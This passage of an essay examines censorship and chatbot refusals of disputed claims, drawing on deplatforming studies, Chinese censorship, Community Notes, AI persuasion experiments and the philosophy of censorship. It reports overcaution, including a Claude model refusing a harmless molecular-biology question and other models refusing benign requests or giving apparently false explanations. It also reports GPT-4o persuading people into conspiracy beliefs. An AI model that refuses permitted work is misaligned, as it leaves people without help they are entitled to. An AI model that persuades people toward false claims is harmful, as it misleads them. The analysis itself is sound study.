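Anti-vaccine posts fell by half or more, but the attention they received did not clearly fall. The researchers think the audience moved to the pages and groups that remained. Links to less moderated sites such as Rumble and Gab became about three times as common.

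The estimate for pages is consistent with anything from a 72% fall in engagement to a 90% rise, so it can't show that removal had no effect. The researchers also couldn't see private groups. Engagement is a poor measure of belief, because some people comment on a post to argue with it.

Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, studied the effects using a panel of more than 500,000 active users. Misinformation from the removed users fell, and their followers also shared less of it. The attack itself probably changed what people posted, so McCabe and colleagues could not say how much of the fall the removals caused. Many users who had shared misinformation without being removed also left Twitter.

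Vaccine scepticism on Twitter grew even though the platform removed vaccine misinformation. In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets from 2020 to 2022. Twitter began the removals in December 2020 and added penalties for repeat offenders in March 2021. The most prominent American sceptics then produced a smaller share of tweets than expected from earlier trends. But the share from all sceptical communities combined rose from about 25% to about 60%.

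This suggests that silencing well-known critics may do little to silence their side if other people can repeat the argument. It doesn't show that the removals backfired, because COVID-19 vaccines became available in the same period and gave sceptics much more to discuss.

In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (2025), Buntain and Snegovaya studied how users reacted to the January 2021 removals by scoring the political lean of the news that 1,778 accounts shared over two years. Users first turned to more extreme sources, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and *HuffPost*, then drifted back towards the centre. Reddit users with similar earlier behaviour became less extreme straight after the January 6 attack, and their longer-term trend did not change. The temporary shift on Twitter may therefore have been a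 response to the removals.

All four studies measured activity on a platform. None of them asked users what they believed or timed how long a particular error survived.

### State censorship

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, measured individual beliefs directly. In an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, they gave some students 18 months of free access to software that bypasses China's internet censorship. Nearly half of those students never used it. Almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites unless the researchers encouraged them to.

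Some of the students with the software also received modest incentives to visit foreign news sites for four months. They kept reading after the incentives ended, and about 23% of the newly exposed students eventually paid to keep their access. They learned about censored events, trusted the government less, and became more pessimistic about China's economic growth and share prices. When the researchers ranked all the students on these measures combined, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

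The experiment therefore shows that censorship can affect what people believe, including about matters of fact. It doesn't show that the students' economic forecasts became more accurate, because more pessimistic forecasts are more accurate only if the earlier ones were too optimistic.

Chen and Yang also estimated that when a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In a simulation based on this figure, access without encouragement did not inform the student population, even when many more students had it. Encouraging everyone did inform the whole population. This is evidence about a community, but it concerns awareness of events rather than the correction of a mistaken claim.

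Removing an AI restriction might similarly change little if few people would have asked for the blocked argument.

A sudden ban can instead lead people to get around it, because it interrupts something they already do. Chen and Yang cite a case that William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts documented in 2018. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Slightly more than half of the users in a sample from mainland China kept posting, which they could do only with software that bypassed the block. One such app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China.

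The same software gave people access to sites that China had blocked for years. New Twitter sign-ups from China rose by more than 600% on the day China blocked Instagram, and blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages received about 160,000 extra views. Most of the new Twitter users had come for entertainment, but some soon began discussing the protests. Instagram still lost almost half of its Chinese users, so the block did reduce access to it. The data record what people could see and chose to look at, but not what they believed.

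The European Union's ban on the Russian state-backed outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022 did not lead to this kind of substitution, at least at first. Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, compared 146,633 Twitter users in EU and non-EU countries. Pro-Russian posting by EU users fell by 13.6%. Among EU users who had interacted with the outlets, or with people who had, it fell by 21.7%. Other frequent posters of pro-Russian content cut their output by 14.5% rather than filling the gap.

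Caesmann and colleagues think that these people had relied on RT and Sputnik for stories and arguments. EU users also posted 17% less about the topics the two outlets emphasised each day. The effect spread beyond the banned outlets, much as short-sale bans in a company's home market raised trading costs abroad.

The researchers could follow users for only two weeks after the ban, and they measured posts, not beliefs. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, found in *Banning RT and Sputnik Across Europe* that some conspiracy groups took the ban as a sign that elites were hiding the truth. Those groups may have become more confident in their beliefs even as pro-Russian posts fell overall.

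### Do people allow for what is missing?

People who know about a restriction should allow for the criticism it hides, as the traders in Diamond and Verrecchia's model do. Real people seem to do this only partly. Chen and Yang's students were moderately aware of censorship, but that awareness did not fully protect them from its effects.

Benjamin Enke tested the adjustment in a laboratory and published the results as *What You See Is All There Is* (2020). A simplified version shows the idea. A participant has to estimate the average of five numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. She sees 110, 130 and 150, and she knows that a rule has hidden the other two because they are below 100. Numbers below 100 average 70, so her best estimate is

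(110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70) / 5 = 106.

Many of Enke's participants ignored the hidden numbers in tasks like this. Ignoring them here would give an estimate of 130. The investors in Edward Miller's model make the same mistake.

This result supports the comparison with short-sale bans, because it implies that people can become overconfident even when they know about a restriction. So telling users that an AI system won't argue against a claim may not be enough to correct their beliefs. Enke's participants had been told the rule and could do the arithmetic. Judging how much criticism of a real claim is missing would be much harder, so he may have understated the problem.

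### Corrections that leave the claim up

X, formerly Twitter, adds corrections to some misleading posts through a system called Community Notes. Volunteers write the notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Meta introduced a similar system in the United States in 2025. These systems are nearly the opposite of a short-sale ban because they leave the claim in place and display criticism prominently beside it.

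In *Community Notes Increase Trust in Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2024), Chiara Drolsbach, Kirill Solovev and Nicolas Pröllochs showed 1,810 Americans posts with either a note explaining the problem or a simple warning. People trusted the explanations more than the warnings, and were better at recognising misleading posts when they saw an explanation.

Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that once a note appeared on a post, the post got about 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than it otherwise would have. Over the whole life of a post, the reductions were only about 12% and 13%, because most people had already seen it by the time the note appeared.

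Yang Gao, Maggie Mengqing Zhang and Huaxia Rui (2025) came closer to measuring whether errors get corrected. Authors were about 32% more likely to delete a post if X showed a critical note publicly than if it kept the note from public view. Some may have deleted their posts out of embarrassment without changing their minds, but other people stopped seeing the claim.

### When an AI system argues

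Conversations with AI can change beliefs that many people had thought were nearly immovable. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. The participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 99% of a sample of the model's claims to be true.

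People in a comparison group talked to the same model about something unrelated, and their beliefs barely changed. This roughly indicates what people lose when an AI system avoids a subject, but it doesn't test refusal, because nobody in the group asked about a conspiracy theory and was turned down.

In *Just the Facts* (2025), the same researchers varied the model's instructions to find out why the conversations worked. The effect survived most changes, but largely disappeared when they stopped the model from using facts and evidence. In another follow-up, Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about as well, so people don't seem to have changed their minds simply because they trusted a machine.

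*Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026) tested whether AI systems can talk people into false beliefs as easily as out of them. Costello and colleagues recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told GPT-4o to argue for or against it. A version without safety restrictions raised belief about as much as it lowered it. The standard version had very similar effects, so OpenAI's restrictions did little to stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories.

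If the arguments for both sides are about equally persuasive, restricting one side could change beliefs considerably in either direction. Whether that helps depends on whether the restricted side is wrong, which nobody knows for certain when a claim is contested. Costello and colleagues also found an alternative to choosing a side, which was to tell GPT-4o to use only accurate information. This made it much less able to promote conspiracy theories. Under such a rule, a critic with good evidence could still get help, unless the model wrongly considered that evidence false.

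Other experiments confirm that persuasive answers needn't be accurate. Valdemar Danry and colleagues found that misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did, according to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025). Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, mostly in arguments about political issues. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

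Warnings may help people resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a general warning gave some protection to participants who saw it before a model tried to change their views. A warning leaves both sides' arguments available, but it could also make people resist a model that is right.

All of these experiments measured individual beliefs or attitudes. The participants talked to a model because researchers asked them to, much as Chen and Yang's students read foreign news because of the incentives. Outside an experiment, a person who is sure of a conspiracy theory may never ask a chatbot to argue against it.

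### When an AI system refuses or hedges

No published experiment seems to test whether an AI system's refusal, compared with an answer, changes how strongly users believe the disputed claim or which source they consult next. Researchers have mostly asked users what they thought of the refusal.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 Americans to rate an AI system's responses to 18 factual questions. Some answers were true and others false, and the system refused zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2 out of 5. Participants preferred even false answers to these refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A short explanation raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 when the system refused two questions, but made little difference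 when it refused four.

The refusals did not make the system's other answers seem more reliable. Users apparently did not infer that a system willing to admit ignorance must be fairly sure of what it does say. But Nahar and colleagues left out divisive topics such as politics, and the explained refusals cited missing or conflicting information, so a user might interpret a refusal to discuss the origin of COVID-19 quite differently.

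A user who is refused might assume that the system was right to refuse. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users liked direct refusals least and minded partial help less. The way the model responded also explained about 22% of the variation in their views of how it ought to respond, while the purpose of the request explained almost none. If seeing a refusal makes it look proper, some users may also conclude that the refused claim is disreputable, as investors may have concluded about the allegations against Wirecard when BaFin took the company's side. The researchers did not test whether users draw that conclusion.

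The evidence on hedged answers is more direct. Wu and colleagues asked 304 Americans how likely various factual claims were to be true and how far they agreed with various opinions, both before and after reading an AI response. The responses varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. Detailed answers with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident answers also moved people towards the model's position, but fewer people switched sides.

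When the model sounded unsure, participants were more likely to move away from its position, often because they had misunderstood it. A heavily hedged answer could therefore leave some users more confident in the claim it was meant to question. But moderate caution did not make answers less persuasive, so an AI system can admit uncertainty and still be useful to a critic of the claim.

Hedging may also lead people to check a claim themselves. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made users more likely to do so. Whether that speeds up correction depends on what they find, because checking will only reinforce the error if other sources repeat it.

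A system that people consider one-sided may lose influence on other subjects. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants were told in a message that a model was politically biased before it tried to correct their misconceptions. They found it about 0.3 standard deviations less persuasive and were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. Their general trust in chatbots fell by 0.1 standard deviations. Visible one-sided refusals might do similar damage, though these participants did not learn of the bias from the model's behaviour.

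### Presenting a settled question as open

False balance means presenting both sides of a question as equally credible when nearly all the evidence supports one of them. An AI system could create it by giving both sides equal space on every subject.

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke assigned 320 students to read different articles about vaccines and autism. Those who read claims for and against a link were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism than those who read only that there is no link. They were also more likely to think that experts disagreed.

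People can be misled in this way even if they know how many experts are on each side. Derek Koehler (2016) told participants how a panel of economists had voted on various questions. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side saw less difference between questions on which nearly all the economists agreed and questions that divided them than those who saw only the votes.

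Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2022) found that stating which way the evidence points can reduce the problem in articles about climate change. An AI system could do the same by making the best case for a minority view and then saying how many specialists accept it.

Leaving a false claim unanswered can do more harm than rebutting it. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019) ran six experiments with 1,773 participants, in which people encountered someone denying the scientific evidence on a subject such as vaccination. The denial did the most harm when nobody replied. Correcting the facts or exposing the misleading technique reduced the damage but didn't remove it entirely.

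These researchers measured individuals' beliefs, attitudes and perceptions of experts. Their results give AI companies a reason not to treat every dispute as evenly balanced. But they chose subjects on which the evidence was already strong, and favoring an apparent consensus could delay correction if it turned out to be wrong. In March 2020, for example, a balanced answer about airborne transmission might have informed someone better than the WHO's view alone.

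### How quickly communities correct errors

Persuading people one at a time has a limited effect on a community. Suppose people who believe a false claim have an average credence of 80%, and talking to a chatbot would lower this by a fifth, or 16 points. If 5% of them would have such a conversation in a given year, a chatbot that refuses to discuss the claim leaves the group's average credence only 0.8 points higher than it would otherwise have been. The difference would be larger if those people then persuaded others.

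A refusal could matter much more if it stopped someone from producing a new objection. A statistician who finds an error in a famous study may need help checking her calculations and writing them up, and thousands of people might read the result. The AI experiments tested people who read arguments, whereas a short seller is valuable because she brings information that other traders don't have.

A better test would give research groups scientific papers with planted errors. Some groups would have an AI system that helps criticise the papers, and others would have one that refuses. The experimenters would regularly ask everyone how confident they were in each claim. They would also record when someone first pointed out an error, how long the rest of the group took to accept it, and whether people with the refusing system used a different one instead. Some papers would need to have no errors,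 because a group that learned to doubt everything would appear to correct its mistakes quickly.

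## Where does an AI restriction differ from a trading ban?

### Finding another source

Some people in the experiment proposed above would open a different AI system when theirs refused. Investors could also get around short-sale bans, using options or foreign listings for example, but these were expensive or did not exist for many shares. Another chatbot is usually free, and a user can also run an open-weight model (one released for anyone to download), use a search engine or ask a colleague. In the 2025 tests by The Future of Free Speech, Grok 4 wrote every post that the other seven models refused.

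Most people rely on one or two assistants. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%, while no other service had more than 7%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% preferred different assistants for different tasks. Saved conversations and uploaded files also make it harder to leave a service. Zou works for Profound, a company with a commercial interest in this market.

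Other estimates of ChatGPT's share vary widely. ChatGPT accounted for more than 81% of the 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, and no rival reached 10% (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported a much lower figure that June. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Counting sessions gives more weight to heavy users, and the six chatbots did not include Microsoft's Copilot or Meta AI. By any of these measures, one company's rules affect a large part of chatbot use.

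Nobody seems to have measured how many users go elsewhere after a refusal. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) comes closest, with a survey from late 2025. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82% used at least two assistants. Censorship made up 15% of the answers to a separate question about frustrations, second only to invented facts at 22%. The 26 Grok users who rated their reasons for choosing it put its content policy first. So some people choose a chatbot because it refuses less. But the researchers recruited mainly through technology forums, whose members probably switch assistants more readily than most people.

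A rough calculation shows how much switching between chatbots could weaken a restriction. Suppose half the critics in the painkiller example need a chatbot to produce their objections, and the chatbot that 58% of them use refuses to help. Suppose also that 57% of the refused critics give up, the share of Zou's respondents who did not divide their tasks between assistants. The restriction then blocks about one objection in six (0.5 × 0.58 × 0.57). After a year of silence, an informed reader should put the chance that the claim is false at about 8%, compared with 5% without a restriction and 20% under a complete ban.

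The 57% figure is probably too high, because a refusal gives people a reason to switch that Zou's respondents may not have had. Substitutes therefore make an AI restriction milder than a trading ban, at least for a critic who notices the refusal. Substitutes help less when the chatbot gives a fluent, one-sided answer, because the user has no obvious reason to look further.

### Do the alternatives differ?

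Switching helps only if the next chatbot behaves differently. In the example above, if every chatbot refused, half of the objections would disappear and the informed reader's figure would rise to 14%.

"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many people rely on the same system or on very similar ones. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the problem in 2021. A scoring rule can look best to each person who adopts it, yet leave everyone worse off because they all make the same mistakes.

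Suppose three chatbots each refuse 20% of requests to criticise a claim. If their refusals are independent, only 0.8% of the requests will be refused by all three. If they always refuse the same requests, 20% will be.

A short-sale ban applies to every broker in a country. AI refusals cannot be more uniform than that within a country, and at present they are far less uniform, as the differences between models in the Oversight Board's test show. But a restriction in a foundation model can affect products built on it anywhere in the world, while a ban applies only in the country that imposes it.

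Chatbots that refuse different things may still give similar answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models and found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

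Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, though, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. Even students who had never met would tend to make the same mistakes. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that the amount of monoculture researchers find depends on how they expect independent models to behave and on which models and questions they choose.

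This problem also affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a forecasting study in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But two forecasters who answered "50%" to every yes-or-no question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception, so some of the 0.77 may come from the method.

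Spiro also looked for signs that models had influenced people, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but a general movement towards the truth explained the change. This is weak evidence against any influence, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also more accurate than any of the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

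Correlated errors make extra opinions less valuable. If *n* forecasters have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model, which makes ten forecasters worth only 1.4. In a simulated prediction market with ten honest AI traders running on one model, the market was right 68% of the time, no better than a single trader alone (70%). Ten human critics who all take their arguments from the same chatbot may add little more than one.

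Researchers disagree about how similar models are when they write freely. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used software that scores how close two texts are in meaning, and reported average similarities of 71 to 82% between different models' responses. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that two responses to the same prompt get a high score even when they express different ideas. Between 20 and 32% of such pairs exceeded the 0.8 threshold used in the original study. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so this effect did not explain all of the similarity. Without responses from people for comparison, though, nobody could say whether the models were unusually alike.

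*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares responses from 23 models in 13 languages with human responses and finds that the models' responses are more alike. Repeated responses from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for responses from different models. A user therefore gets more variety by switching models than by asking the same one again, but probably less than by asking several people.

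For disputed claims, variety of facts matters more than variety of wording. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gathered 70 million claims that 27 models had made about 155 topics. The range of claims had grown substantially over three years, but every model still had a narrower range than the top 40 pages of a Google search. The range was wider for models that could consult search results, and narrower for larger models than for smaller ones.

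A wider range of claims isn't always better, since some of the additional ones may be false. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) looked only at valid answers and explanations, and found that leading models often repeated a few standard ones when many others would have been correct. A critic looking for an unusual but sound objection could miss it even if every model was willing to help.

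Search engines offer more variety, but they may not be fully independent of chatbots, many of which use a search engine to look up recent events. Google has about 90% of the general search market outside China, and Stucke, in *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas* (2026), argues that rival chatbots must rely on its results or fall behind. That seems too strong, because a chatbot can use a smaller search engine such as Bing and accept somewhat worse results. Still, a user who checks a chatbot's answer on Google may find the same pages the chatbot used.

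Open refusals are currently milder than a legal ban because AI companies don't all refuse the same requests. Shared omissions could be worse, because a user who gets the same incomplete answer from three chatbots may reasonably, but wrongly, take their agreement as confirmation.

### What users can see

When the SEC banned short sales in 2008, it published a list of the companies covered and an end date. AI companies rarely publish a list of the claims their systems will not argue for, or a date when those restrictions will end.

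A user who gets an open refusal at least knows that something is missing. Older models tended to use a fixed phrase. Li and colleagues found 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of these were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. Refusals also differ by company. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports tests in which OpenAI's o3 refused sensitive requests outright more often than other models did, while Claude models usually gave at least some explanation.

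An explanation helps only if it is true, and the Oversight Board found some that were apparently false. A bare refusal may mislead people less than a detailed one, because nobody would mistake "I can't assist with that" for an assessment of the evidence.

Other restrictions may look like technical faults, which an ordinary user would probably blame on the internet connection. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) reports 95 errors from 37,500 requests to a range of models. The researchers first blamed their own software, so they rebuilt it and retried failed requests up to five times. The errors continued, and about 70% of them concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Two models from the French company Mistral produced most of the errors. The researchers suspect that developers had designed or trained some models to avoid the subject, but could not confirm this.

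A one-sided answer may contain no sign of a restriction. The user is then in the same position as the unaware reader in the painkiller example.

Even when a chatbot refuses openly, most of the people affected never see the refusal. It happens in a private conversation, so a critic who gives up on writing her objection knows why, but her potential readers see only that nobody has objected. To correct for the missing objections, readers would have to know what the chatbot refuses, how many critics depend on it and how many of them find another way to publish. The dealer in Diamond and Verrecchia's model can adjust her prices only because she knows comparable facts about her market.

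In the calculation above, a reader who is unaware of the restriction keeps her estimate at 5% when it should be 8%, or 14% if every chatbot refuses. These errors are smaller than the one a complete, hidden ban would cause, but she is unlikely to discover them.

An AI restriction is less visible than an announced trading ban, though researchers can detect some of what users miss. They can send a chatbot the same request 100 times, as Dai and colleagues did, or ask for both sides of many disputes and compare the answers. They couldn't do this with a newspaper editor who quietly rejects certain articles. But their results may go out of date at the chatbot's next update, and most users will never see them.

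### Objections that never get written

A short seller usually does her research before she trades, so a ban mostly holds back information she already has. It may also discourage research, because fewer people will spend weeks studying a company's accounts if they can't profit from what they find. An AI restriction can interfere more directly, while a critic is still looking up earlier work, checking a calculation or drafting her argument.

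Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick documented a refusal to help with legitimate research in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). They wanted a report on a method for finding microbes in patient samples, which contain so much human DNA that microbial DNA is hard to find. The method breaks open human cells with saponin, a soap-like plant compound, then destroys the released DNA with an enzyme. The researchers asked why this works best in very salty conditions.

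Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer because of biosecurity concerns. The older Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models all produced reports, in 3 to 27 minutes. Quick, an expert in the subject, graded the best reports from two of the open-weight models at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. One of the 85% reports cost five cents. The refusal hindered the researchers very little because they knew which other models to try and could judge the results.

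This was one question, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers. But Constantinides describes a wider pattern of erratic refusals. In one week, an earlier Opus model refused to explain the basic term "k-mer" (a short stretch of genetic sequence) but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* also reports clear cases of models refusing harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

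The biosecurity filter is meant to prevent people from making biological weapons, not to protect a disputed claim. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported such work. But such a filter can still hinder one side of a factual dispute. Someone testing the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory may need to ask how laboratories modify viruses, while someone studying animals at the Huanan market can ask mostly about trade records and infected species. This effect is plausible, but there seems to be no documented case of it changing a scientific debate.

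If a restriction does stop research, the effects will differ from those of a short-sale ban. In Hong and Stein's model, the pessimists already have information that can come out later. If nobody has worked out an objection, someone still has to find the error after the restriction ends. Public confidence might stay too high for longer and then decline gradually, without the crash that the model predicts. The damage would also be harder to notice without a crash.

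A short-sale ban takes away something investors had been able to do for years, whereas a chatbot's refusal usually leaves a critic with the tools everyone had before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. People found errors in scientific papers then too. The critic is at a greater disadvantage if supporters of the claim get help that critics don't, because supporters can then publish more papers and answer objections faster while the critic checks everything by hand.

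An AI restriction could be worse than a trading ban in that it can prevent an objection from existing at all. The evidence so far is much less alarming. In the saponin case, the researchers got an answer from another model within minutes.

### One claim, three responses

In Constantinides and Quick's test, some of the models also repeated the claim that saponin-based methods cannot detect RNA viruses, such as influenza, and cited a study that had not tested RNA. The claim could still be true, but that study is not evidence for it. This section uses the claim as a worked example. The rest of the example is hypothetical, and no AI company is known to restrict the claim.

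A hypothetical hospital scientist has to decide whether her laboratory should use the method. At first she thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. Then she hears about the study and assumes that it tested RNA viruses. She judges that such a result would be four times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, so her confidence in the claim rises from 50% to 80%. Before deciding, she asks a chatbot for the best arguments on each side.

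Under a one-sided refusal, the chatbot argues that the method misses RNA viruses and cites the study, but declines to argue the opposite because a mistaken test result could harm patients. The scientist has already heard about this study, but she can't tell from the answer that it is the same one, so she counts it as a second, independent finding of the same strength. Her odds that the method misses RNA viruses rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. She rejects the method, so her laboratory never tests whether it works on RNA viruses. Asking another chatbot might not help, because it might cite the same study.

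With a two-sided refusal, the chatbot will not discuss the method at all. The scientist stays at 80% and knows that she has learned nothing. She may read the study herself and discover that it didn't include RNA, or ask a colleague who already knows. If she is too busy to do either, she will probably still reject the method, but no more confidently than before.

If the chatbot gives a full answer, it presents both arguments and points out that the study did not test RNA. The scientist then loses her only reason for moving from 50% to 80%, so she should go back to 50%. She shouldn't go to zero, because a lack of evidence for the claim doesn't show that the method works. The chatbot could also suggest a test, such as adding a known amount of a harmless RNA virus to several samples, treating half with saponin, and comparing how much virus remains between the two halves.

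If that test showed that the method does miss RNA viruses, the one-sided answer would have left her closest to the truth, but only by luck. A chatbot can give the full answer only if it also checks what the study tested. Some of the models in Constantinides and Quick's test didn't check, even though they were willing to answer the question.

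## When could restricting a disputed claim be justified?

In *The Censor's Burden*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi (2024) argues that good evidence against a claim, or even knowledge that it is false, isn't enough to justify censoring it. On this view, a company couldn't justify restricting a claim just by saying that it has good evidence and so isn't relying on luck to be right.

### Believing a claim and blocking evidence against it

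Joshi starts with a researcher who finds a statistically significant link between two variables in a fairly large sample. She may reasonably conclude that one causes the other. But she can't reasonably ignore later studies, which might fail to find the link or might reveal a third factor that explains it. Believing something takes less justification than shutting out all future evidence against it.

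A censor shuts out evidence on other people's behalf, so she needs good reason to expect that future evidence against her view will be absent, weak or misleading. She also needs good reason to think that many people are gullible about the subject and would draw the wrong conclusion. Even weak evidence has some value. If a coin lands heads in nine of its first ten tosses and then lands tails, you should still think it is biased, but with slightly less confidence.

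Knowing that a claim is true isn't enough to justify ignoring new evidence against it. You could argue that any such evidence must be misleading, but the philosopher Gilbert Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge you used to have. Joshi adds that people sometimes think they know things they don't. If you know which restaurant your friends have chosen, you can justifiably drive there, but you shouldn't switch off your phone, because the plan might change.

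John Stuart Mill made an earlier version of this argument in *On Liberty*, where he wrote that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." He thought it reasonable to act on an opinion that had survived every challenge, but not to assume it was true in order to prevent challenges. His example was Newton's physics, which people could trust because anyone was free to challenge it.

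Joshi asks what would have happened if censors had protected Newton's physics from criticism in 1859, when Mill's book appeared. Einstein's theory might never have reached the public. People today would also have less reason to trust Newton than people did in 1859, because scientists might have found contrary evidence and kept quiet, or never looked for it, since they have little reason to do research they can't publish. So a censor's justification weakens over time, even if it was strong at first.

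The philosopher David Lewis imagined an inquisitor who debates heretics with an open mind, remains unconvinced and then burns them. If Joshi is right, even an inquisitor whose research justified censorship at first would lose that justification as the censorship continued.

AI models can make this problem worse. A model learns from text collected up to a certain date, and a restriction trained into it reflects what its developers believed around that time. A restriction based on the WHO's March 2020 statement that COVID-19 was not airborne would have been out of date within months, but people might have kept using the model for years.

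### Narrow and wide censorship

Joshi calls censorship narrow if it blocks only the argument that a particular piece of evidence counts against a claim, and wide if it blocks any evidence against the claim. Suppose a company wants to protect the view that the saponin method can detect RNA viruses. The restriction would be narrow if the company's chatbot refused only to cite the study that didn't test RNA as evidence against that view. It would be wide if the chatbot refused to make any case that the method misses RNA viruses.

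The company could justify the narrow restriction by reading the study, but to justify the wide one it would have to predict the results of experiments nobody has done.

Narrow censorship can still hide something useful. A reader who looked up the study for the wrong reason might notice a different problem with the method, such as damage to certain bacteria. The censor would have to be confident that such discoveries were unlikely or unimportant. Readers also know things the censor doesn't, so a specialist might see the importance of a result that means nothing to the censor.

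Joshi doubts that people are gullible enough to justify most censorship. He cites research by Hugo Mercier and others suggesting that people check new claims against what they already believe and that mass persuasion often fails. GPT-4o's success in promoting conspiracy theories gives more reason for concern, but it was equally successful at debunking them, so a company could use it to rebut an argument instead of blocking it.

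### Suppressing a claim without calling it false

A company might restrict a claim because it thinks the claim is dangerous, whether or not the claim is true. In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer who later became a judge, argued against Mill that someone can silence an opinion she believes, or one she has no view about, because she thinks people shouldn't discuss it. She isn't assuming that she is infallible about whether the opinion is true.

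Stephen valued liberty for its contribution to society's well-being, according to Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993). He rejected any simple rule about which liberties to protect and wanted to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of compulsion in each case. On this approach, Facebook could have defended its 2021 rule by arguing that posts calling the virus man-made would encourage attacks on Asian Americans, without taking a position on the virus's origin.

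Mill considered this defence and replied that "the usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion." A censor who claims to know that a belief is harmful still assumes she is infallible, but about whether the belief is harmful rather than whether it is true. Joshi adds that claims about harm to a whole society are hard to test, because nobody can randomly assign beliefs to countries. A belief that is useful during a war may become harmful afterwards, and people would have to be free to discuss it to find out.

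Stephen was right that suppressing a claim doesn't require certainty that it is false. But whether the claim is true usually affects how much harm suppressing it does. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, suppressing that claim could leave dangerous laboratory practices in place. Joshi thinks a censor would share responsibility for such decisions, much as a doctor is to blame for prescribing a harmful drug if she skipped the reading that would have warned her.

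### Withholding evidence to improve people's beliefs

Some philosophers defend epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry without her consent to improve her beliefs. Alvin Goldman's main example in *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991) is the courtroom. A judge may stop jurors from hearing about a defendant's past crimes because the jurors would probably give those crimes too much weight. The jurors then have less evidence but may be more likely to reach the correct verdict.

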